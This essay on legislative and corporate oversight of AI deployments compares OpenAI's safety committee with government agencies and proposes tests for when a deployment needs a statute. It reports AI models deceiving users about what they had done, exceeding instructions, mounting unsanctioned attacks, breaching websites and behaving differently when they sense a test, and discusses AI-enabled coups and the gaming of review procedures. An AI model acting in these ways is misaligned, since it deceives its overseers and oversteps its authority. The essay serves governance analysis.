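OpenAI's directors apparently did not know about the missing approval. In a 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Keach Hagey writes that an employee mentioned it to one director in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which executives had not raised it. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

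Selective information may be the hardest of these failures to fix by giving a committee more power, because directors can't halt a test they haven't heard of. Delaware law also gives them little reason to look for undisclosed tests, since section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers report.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors eventually used their strongest power and dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board's legal authority over management was not enough to keep him out when employees and investors sided with him.

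OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman was one of its first members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI reorganised the committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with three other directors and without Altman.

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the resulting commitments, including the committee's power to halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit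 it.

People often describe this as a new power, but it wasn't. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) traces the committee's authority to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The agreements mainly made that power harder to remove or weaken:

- The committee stays with the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
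- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard the shareholders' financial interests.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters.
- OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The last commitment concerns whether a company can dissolve its committee at will. Google could abolish its council without asking anyone, whereas OpenAI has to notify a public official before dissolving its committee. OpenAI doesn't need the official's consent, but the official would at least have time to object.

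The agreements do less to prevent company leaders from sharing information selectively. The committee relies on OpenAI's leadership to brief it on the safety results of major releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its procedure for handling severe risks, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. This access would not have helped in 2022, when executives had not told the directors either.

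The agreements also don't protect the staff who produce the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this but does not dispute that separate leaders now handle biological, cyber and other risks. It says they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. A single head might give the committee a clearer account than several teams would, or might make it easier for one person's view to prevail.

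Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Outsiders can't tell whether a committee that never uses its veto would approve anything, has had nothing to object to, or has led managers to drop plans they expected it to block.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessors, including by failing to tell people what it had and hadn't done. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it also went beyond its instructions without checking back. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that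 Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and making it persistent enough to finish.

OpenAI made this decision without an order from a regulator, but it is less clear who inside the company made it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns that researchers had voiced, and Jain explained it to the press, but neither the company's statement nor the coverage credited the Safety and Security Committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, senior managers probably decided on the advice of safety staff. The episode is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release, but it doesn't answer Weissman because there is no evidence that the committee stopped this one.

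Conditions were unusually favourable. Safety staff had bad results before any customer depended on the model. OpenAI still had a new product to sell, because GPT-6 Astra had come out only that month. It also planned to build later versions on the same underlying model, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company was under outside pressure too, as its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

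One case can't show which of these mattered most. But the Australian officials behind Robodebt, who also had a clear internal warning, expected to save money by going ahead, whereas at OpenAI going ahead might have been worse for the company than waiting.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. On the day OpenAI shelved its successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Even so, an outside tester had found troubling behavior in a model that had already passed OpenAI's internal process. OpenAI also sets the standards its models must meet, and by August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging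 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) argues that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but that no private company should make that decision, because competitors may not show the same restraint and every developer earns more by having the best model on the market. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe to release. Current law requires less than this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish and follow safety procedures, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the Act. The Act resembles a framework statute in that it leaves each release decision to the developer, but it governs private companies and does not authorize any agency to use AI.

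### Where the comparison breaks down

Shareholders who dislike a board's decision can sell their shares, and customers can buy from another company, so companies face pressure even when their committees are weak. Agencies don't face this pressure, because a disabled person can't claim the same benefit from another government. This is a reason to demand more of an agency's internal body than of a company's committee.

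But this difference is easy to exaggerate. Pupils in a school with Axon's drones would have been neither customers nor shareholders of Axon, so they would have had no more chance to opt out than a benefit claimant. Customers who threaten to leave can also push a company to be less cautious. Jackson notes that when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

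A company may generally sell whatever the law doesn't forbid, so its committee only has to judge whether a lawful release is wise. An agency needs legal authority for what it does, and a committee can't supply that, however independent and well informed it is. The company cases are therefore evidence about how well committees work, but not about what an Act permits.

A company can also refuse a use it dislikes, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, but a benefits agency has to decide every claim. Its AI board therefore has a strong reason not to halt use C once the agency relies on it, whereas OpenAI's customers could keep using the previous model if a new one was held back.

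Resignation probably also works less well in government. The nine members who resigned from Axon's ethics board had other jobs and published their reasons within days, whereas officials on an agency's board usually owe it confidentiality and depend on it for their careers. However, outsiders have better ways to find out what an agency's board knew. Legislators can question a minister, auditors can demand the test results, and in many countries a claimant can request the minutes. Axon's board, by contrast, saw the company's drone plans only because Axon chose to show them.

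## Tests for which deployments need a law

A committee can't give an agency power that it lacks, so someone has to work out in advance which deployments should go to the legislature. The doctrines and statutes on automation suggest six tests, which are proposals for where to draw the line. No court or legislature applies all six, and an agency that failed one might still win in court.

- **Rights.** A deployment needs a law if it takes away a right, or a procedural protection, that people had under the old way of working.
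- **Discretion.** It needs a law if the system will make a choice that the statute leaves to an official's judgment, and no official will consider the case.
- **Numbers.** It needs a law if it will affect more people in a year than a limit the legislature has fixed.
- **Reversibility.** It needs a law if the agency could not correct the system's errors, or return to the old way of working, within a period set in advance.
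- **Outside judgment.** It needs a law if someone outside the agency can change how cases turn out without the agency's approval.
- **Balance of power.** It needs a law if it removes officials who could refuse or report an unlawful order and leaves no equally effective check.

### What the system does to people

The rights test, like the essentiality doctrine, starts from the effect on the person, so an agency can't avoid it by calling a system decision support. It stops people from losing a hearing just because managers have found a cheaper procedure. An agency can mostly apply the test before deployment by comparing the old and new procedures on paper, although it may discover only later that the system's errors fall on one group. The test goes wrong with a system that only approves claims. The agency would need no law because the system takes nothing from any claimant, but a lenient system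 could pay millions to people the legislature never meant to support.

One argument for requiring a law when a system affects many people is that an official who misreads a rule harms one caseload, while a program repeats the mistake in every case. Sales points out that the English courts have no formal process for examining all the challenges to one algorithm together, so judges may be slow to see a pattern. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also links scale to the constitutional doubt about whether governments may delegate core functions to autonomous systems that nobody can meaningfully oversee. An agency can easily forecast how many people a system will affect, but that number is a poor guide to importance. A test based on it would require a law for a password-reset tool with a million users but not for a system that chooses twelve suspects to detain without trial.

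Reversibility matters because internal approval is attractive mainly for letting officials correct mistakes quickly. An agency can usually pay a wrongly refused claimant later, though a late payment won't restore a lost home. Undoing the whole system may be harder. Sales notes that a court that finds one automated decision unlawful may face many similar past decisions. He found it difficult to identify a case in which a court expected chaos and granted the remedy anyway, although judges have declared that they would enforce the law even then. An agency can estimate much of the difficulty beforehand, for instance by working out how many trained staff it will still have after two years. The reversibility test is too strict for ambulance dispatch. Nobody can undo the harm from a late ambulance, but that was equally true when people did the dispatching, and if the new software were faster, people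 could die while the service waited for a statute.

### Who makes the choice

When a legislature leaves a choice to an official, it expects a person to make that choice and answer for it. Where the law fixes one answer, the agency has no such choice to hand to a machine, which is the reasoning behind section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act. Lawyers can apply this discretion test before a system is deployed by reading the statute. The Government of Canada draws a similar line in its guide to the directive on automated decisions. The directive covers programs that replace or assist an official's judgment, but not a program that enforces a minimum age of 18 set by regulation. But the discretion test would have allowed Robodebt, because averaging someone's income takes no judgment, even though the rule the system applied had no basis in law.

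The test of outside judgment comes from the American cases on subdelegation and is meant to keep responsibility with the body the legislature chose. An agency can apply the test by reading its contract with the supplier, and can often pass it by changing the contract to require the agency's consent before any new version is used. An agency that wrote its own software for refusing claims would pass without changing anything, but its claimants would be no better off.

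### When software replaces people who could refuse

Suppose a minister secretly tells the benefits agency to refuse claims from towns that voted for the opposition. If 2,000 officials decide claims, the minister needs many of them to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, ask for the order in writing or tell a member of the legislature. Under use C, the minister might need only the five people who control the system's settings. The order is just as illegal, but far fewer people can stop or expose it. The agency may have replaced the officials only to save on salaries, and unintentionally removed a check on the minister.

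Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They observe that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, which spreads power through society. AI could end that dependence if leaders replaced staff with systems "singularly loyal" to them. One of their examples of officials refusing is from October 1973, when the US Attorney General and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals made the dismissal a public scandal. In one of their imagined scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the president replaces staff anyway, and the courts allow it.

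Davidson and colleagues worry most about armies, because some past coups succeeded with a few dozen soldiers. They also describe slower routes, such as automating an electoral commission or enforcing laws selectively against opponents. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, and in April 2025 they thought existing systems were far from that. They don't expect systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because they think lawyers and the public will press for AI that obeys the law.

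*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a version that needs less advanced technology. Rozenshtein argues that the real limit on American presidents has been practical, because one person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could act as a "cognitive proxy", checking every memo and decision against what the president would probably want. He thinks today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough. He also describes four ways AI could expand what a president does: more frequent emergencies, enforcement of every minor violation, government messages on a huge scale, and military systems too secret and fast to oversee. Control over staff would make these other powers easier to use.

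Officials resist orders to break the law partly because the law gives them reasons to. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains that the law protects American civil servants who refuse to break it, while those who agree may face prosecution under a later president. Some officials also leak information, which is how the public learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Software has none of these motives unless someone builds in a substitute.

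A well-intentioned government can also create the danger through the procedures it leaves to its successors. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, sets out a formal model of how this could happen. It divides an executive's possible actions into clearly lawful, clearly unlawful and contested ones, and a review procedure marks each action "pass" or "flag". The next government inherits the procedure and, with some probability, is autocratic. If the procedure is standardized and predictable, the new leaders can try out contested actions until they learn which ones pass. Once the system reliably catches blatant violations, making it both more standardized and easier to audit can therefore increase the risk. This is a result from a model, not a finding about any real government, but it is a reason to doubt that logs and audits can fully replace officials who exercise their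 own judgment.

### Objections to the balance-of-power test

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith asks why officials who obstruct an elected president should be protected, when voters did not elect them and they obstruct lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. Rozenshtein replies that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may better express the popular will, though he accepts that the dispute then becomes one about democratic theory. Goldsmith's objection has less force against a test that only requires a legislative vote, because the legislature is also elected and can let the executive replace the officials with AI. An executive that replaced them without that vote would be loosening a check on itself.

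Goldsmith also supposes that the AI is bound by law. A system that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect people better than officials do, since many officials went along with Robodebt. If someone could demonstrate such a system, the agency would pass the test, because an effective check would remain. Nobody yet knows exactly how to build one. Davidson and colleagues ask what such a system should do when two authorities disagree about the law, and note that leaders could feed it false information.

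Abraham Lincoln used the telegraph to direct his generals from Washington, and every advance in communications since has strengthened presidents. Rozenshtein accepts calling AI the next step, as long as people recognize that it is a large one. But if AI differs from earlier technology only in degree, the test also covers too many ordinary tools. A tax office that starts scanning paper returns may lose hundreds of typists, any of whom might have leaked something, yet few people would want the legislature to vote on scanners. The test should count only officials whose cooperation would be needed to carry out an unlawful order.

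Goldsmith doubts that the US government is competent enough to build anything like this within three to five years. Rozenshtein agrees about the most extreme version but thinks self-contained decisions on individual cases would be easy to automate. A president could use a system like Use C to score every asylum application and tune it to approve almost nobody, and a successor could tune it the other way.

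*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) objects for the opposite reason, arguing that AI will gradually take over judgment rather than seize power in a coup, leaving rulers dependent on their systems for information. It cites Robodebt as an example of software that shielded ministers from the suffering their policy caused. Software does make such shielding easier, but in Robodebt people kept the crucial legal warning out of the Cabinet paper. A minister who no longer understands the department has lost control of it, which is a reason to keep people making discretionary choices but doesn't show that a minister who understands the system will use it lawfully.

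Before deployment, an agency can list the posts it will remove, the orders the officials in them could have obstructed, and the people who will be able to change the system's settings. It can also find out whether a change would leave a record that outsiders see. That record matters because, as DiNapoli (2026) warns in a response to Rozenshtein, a model centred on the Oval Office could reshape government records as well as decisions. The agency can't predict how many officials would have refused.

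### Combining the tests

Scoring a deployment on every test and adding up the points, as the Canadian impact assessment does, can hide a serious effect on rights. The assessment's 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, according to the Government of Canada, but only 60 of these are for the type of decision and its impact on people. A system with the worst possible answers on both, and no points elsewhere, would score 36%. That is Level II, at which the system may make the final decision, though a real system would also get points for its data and design. The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know, so a project looks safer when officials know less about it. Officials can still answer such questions early. They complete the questionnaire, which covers whether the project needs new legal authority, at the design stage and again before launch.

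A better rule would use the tests for different purposes. A clear "yes" on rights, discretion or the balance of power should be enough to require a law, because in each case the agency wants to take away something the legislature gave to claimants or officials. The damage an error could do depends on how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed, so those two tests should determine how detailed the permission is and how long it lasts. The agency can usually address its reliance on outside judgment in its contract with the supplier.

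The table applies the tests to the imaginary disability agency. It assumes that the benefits Act does not mention computers, that officials using A still open the file, and that payments continue during an investigation under B.

| Test | A: file summaries | B: fraud ranking | C: automatic decisions | D: rewritten guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | No, an official still decides | Slightly, people with high scores face investigation | Yes, claimants lose consideration by a person | Yes, some people stop qualifying |
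| Discretion | No, the official weighs the evidence | Little, since the agency already chooses whom to investigate | Yes, "severely disabled" calls for judgment | Yes, a walking distance is a policy choice |
| Numbers | Every claimant, indirectly | Everyone scored, but few investigated | Every claimant | Every claimant |
| Reversibility | Easy, staff can go back to the file | Fairly easy while payments continue | Hard once experienced staff have left | Easy for the text, hard for past refusals |
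| Outside judgment | Only if updates go unchecked | Only if updates go unchecked | Only if updates go unchecked, but with direct effect | Yes, if nobody reviews the supplier's model's text |
| Balance of power | No, the staff remain | Some, because a few people choose the targets | Yes, officials who could refuse are gone | Some, because fewer people see the drafts |
| **Verdict** | Internal approval, published | Public comment | Specific statute, time-limited at first | Public comment on a text that an accountable person chose |

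The conclusion about D assumes that the Act lets a minister set the walking distance and that the minister chooses among the model's drafts. An agency that adopted whatever text the model produced would need a statute allowing software to make rules, and a legislature would be unwise to pass one. The guide to Canada's directive expressly covers summaries for officials who determine eligibility and estimates of the probability of fraud, so it covers A and B as well as C. For systems that support policy decisions, it recommends only voluntary compliance. This is a gap, because a change in the guidance could affect more people than a year of bad summaries.

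### Facts that change the answers

**Number of claims.** If the agency runs use C on ten old files and sends nobody the results, it can approve the test itself. If it refuses ten real claims, it needs the same legal power as it would to refuse ten million, though a short clause in a statute authorizing the trial would be enough. The Canadian guide also treats a pilot as live once its output contributes to decisions about real people. At ten million claims, even summaries deserve public comment, because if one in a hundred omits something that matters, 100,000 people are at risk.

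**Appeal to a person.** A quick appeal, with payments continuing in the meantime, makes errors easier to reverse but doesn't fully replace a first decision by a person. Suppose use C wrongly refuses 1,000 claims and one claimant in five appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, 800 people get nothing. An appeal could justify a less detailed statute for C, but not the absence of one. Removing appeals from use B would matter more, because someone wrongly suspected could no longer get the mistake corrected. Public comment would then no longer be enough.

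**A fixed rule or an agent that interprets its instructions.** If C only checked age and residence for a flat-rate payment, it would exercise no discretion, and a framework statute covering many such payments would be enough. The agency would still need to show that its rule matched the Act. An agent told to decide who is "severely disabled" fills gaps in its instructions as it works, so it needs specific permission even if it makes fewer errors.

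**If the vendor updated the model monthly**, after a year the agency would be running the twelfth successor to the model it approved. Internal approval of A should lapse unless staff test each version. Under B, an unchecked update could change overnight who comes under suspicion. For C, the statute should forbid updates that the agency has not accepted.

The agency could also change use C so that the system pays the clear cases and sends all the others to officials. Nobody would then be refused without a person considering the claim. A framework statute could permit this, with a limit on mistaken payments and a requirement to keep enough officials to decide the remaining cases.

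### Matching the form of permission to the deployment

| Form of permission | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Internal approval with publication | Officials still make each decision, and nobody loses a protection |
| Public comment | The agency has the power, but must choose who bears a burden or how to apply a standard |
| Framework statute | Many similar systems apply fixed rules, or intrude on people in ways that general conditions can limit |
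| Specific statute | A system takes over discretion, or replaces officials whose cooperation an unlawful order would need |
| Time-limited statute | A specific statute is necessary, but evidence is thin or the system would be hard to withdraw |

Publication should cover the system's purpose, version and test results, and the name of the official who approved it. Use B would require a framework statute instead of public comment if the agency suspended payments automatically or added bank records and social media posts.

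O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve individual AI systems for certain functions, and how it could judge their safety. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress authorize high-capability systems before the executive deploys them. If legislators required an outside body to report on error rates, they could vote on the task and its conditions without judging the model themselves.

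A time limit addresses a different problem, that legislators who vote first have the least evidence. Under an ordinary statute, a disappointing system continues until a majority votes to stop it, and in the US the president can veto the repeal. If permission expires after three years, supporters need a majority to renew it, and a veto can't keep the system going. Peterson finds that governments may struggle to reverse an expansion of AI, which is another reason to set the expiry date at the start.

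Rozenshtein proposes that emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. A benefits system needs longer, because appeals take months and auditors need the results of those appeals. But an expiry date achieves little if the executive can extend it alone. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president continues them, and Rozenshtein counted more than 40 still in force in 2025. Renewal should therefore require a vote by the legislature, after an independent report. The agency should also keep enough trained staff to run the programme without the system, or legislators will have no choice but to renew.

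Rozenshtein acknowledges that a president can veto such a law, interpret it narrowly or classify the systems it covers, and that human review can become a rubber stamp. A legislature controlled by the executive's party may also renew anything. Even so, a public vote makes it harder to remove a check unnoticed.

### Many small deployments

An agency could reach use C without ever proposing it if use A grows from summaries into suggested decisions, and then into drafted refusals that officials barely have time to read. An internal body could reasonably approve each step as a small change from the last.

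Staffing can shrink in the same way. If ten successive projects each remove 5% of the remaining officials who decide claims, about 40% of those officials will be gone by the end, though no single project looked like a threat to the balance of power.

The remedy is to compare the whole process, from application to final decision, with how it worked on a fixed date. The Canadian directive partly allows for this, since it covers automation at any point in a decision. But officials complete the impact assessment for one project at a time, so they may never see the combined effect. An agency could report each year how long officials spend on a case, how often they depart from the system's suggestion, and how many posts with the power to refuse remain. The framework statute could then require the agency to return to the legislature when, say, a quarter of those posts had gone. Any such threshold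 is somewhat arbitrary, but without one the agency decides for itself when its small changes add up to a large one.

The test should apply to each statutory decision separately, such as whether to award a benefit. If legislators added together every AI tool in government, the total would always look large and be of little use to them. The exception is when departments share a supplier. If twelve departments use one model to decide claims, a single change to it could affect them all, and no department's own assessment would reveal this.

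### Upgrades that change what was approved

The Canadian guide usefully treats an older system as new if the department upgrades its analytical capability, applies it to different people or uses it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches, a change of hosting and minor retraining don't count. But the department decides what is minor, and a modest update to a language model can change outcomes in ways that don't appear in any description of the update.

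Comparing results is more reliable. The agency keeps 10,000 past claims and runs them through the old and new versions. Suppose the new version turns 200 refusals into awards and 100 awards into refusals. The number of awards rises by only 100, or 1% of the claims, but 300 claims get a different result. Officials should read all 300. If the changes correct earlier misreadings, the internal body can accept the upgrade. If most of them concern people who can walk fifty metres only on good days, the new version has changed policy, and whoever has the power to set that policy must approve it.

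The agency must update the test claims, because old ones become unrepresentative, and run each one more than once, because a language model may answer the same claim differently on two runs. It also needs a contract that keeps the old version of the system available while staff compare it with the new one. If the test cases never change, a later minister could tune the system to pass them while treating other claimants differently, which is the weakness Peterson describes. An outside auditor should therefore keep some of the cases secret from the agency.
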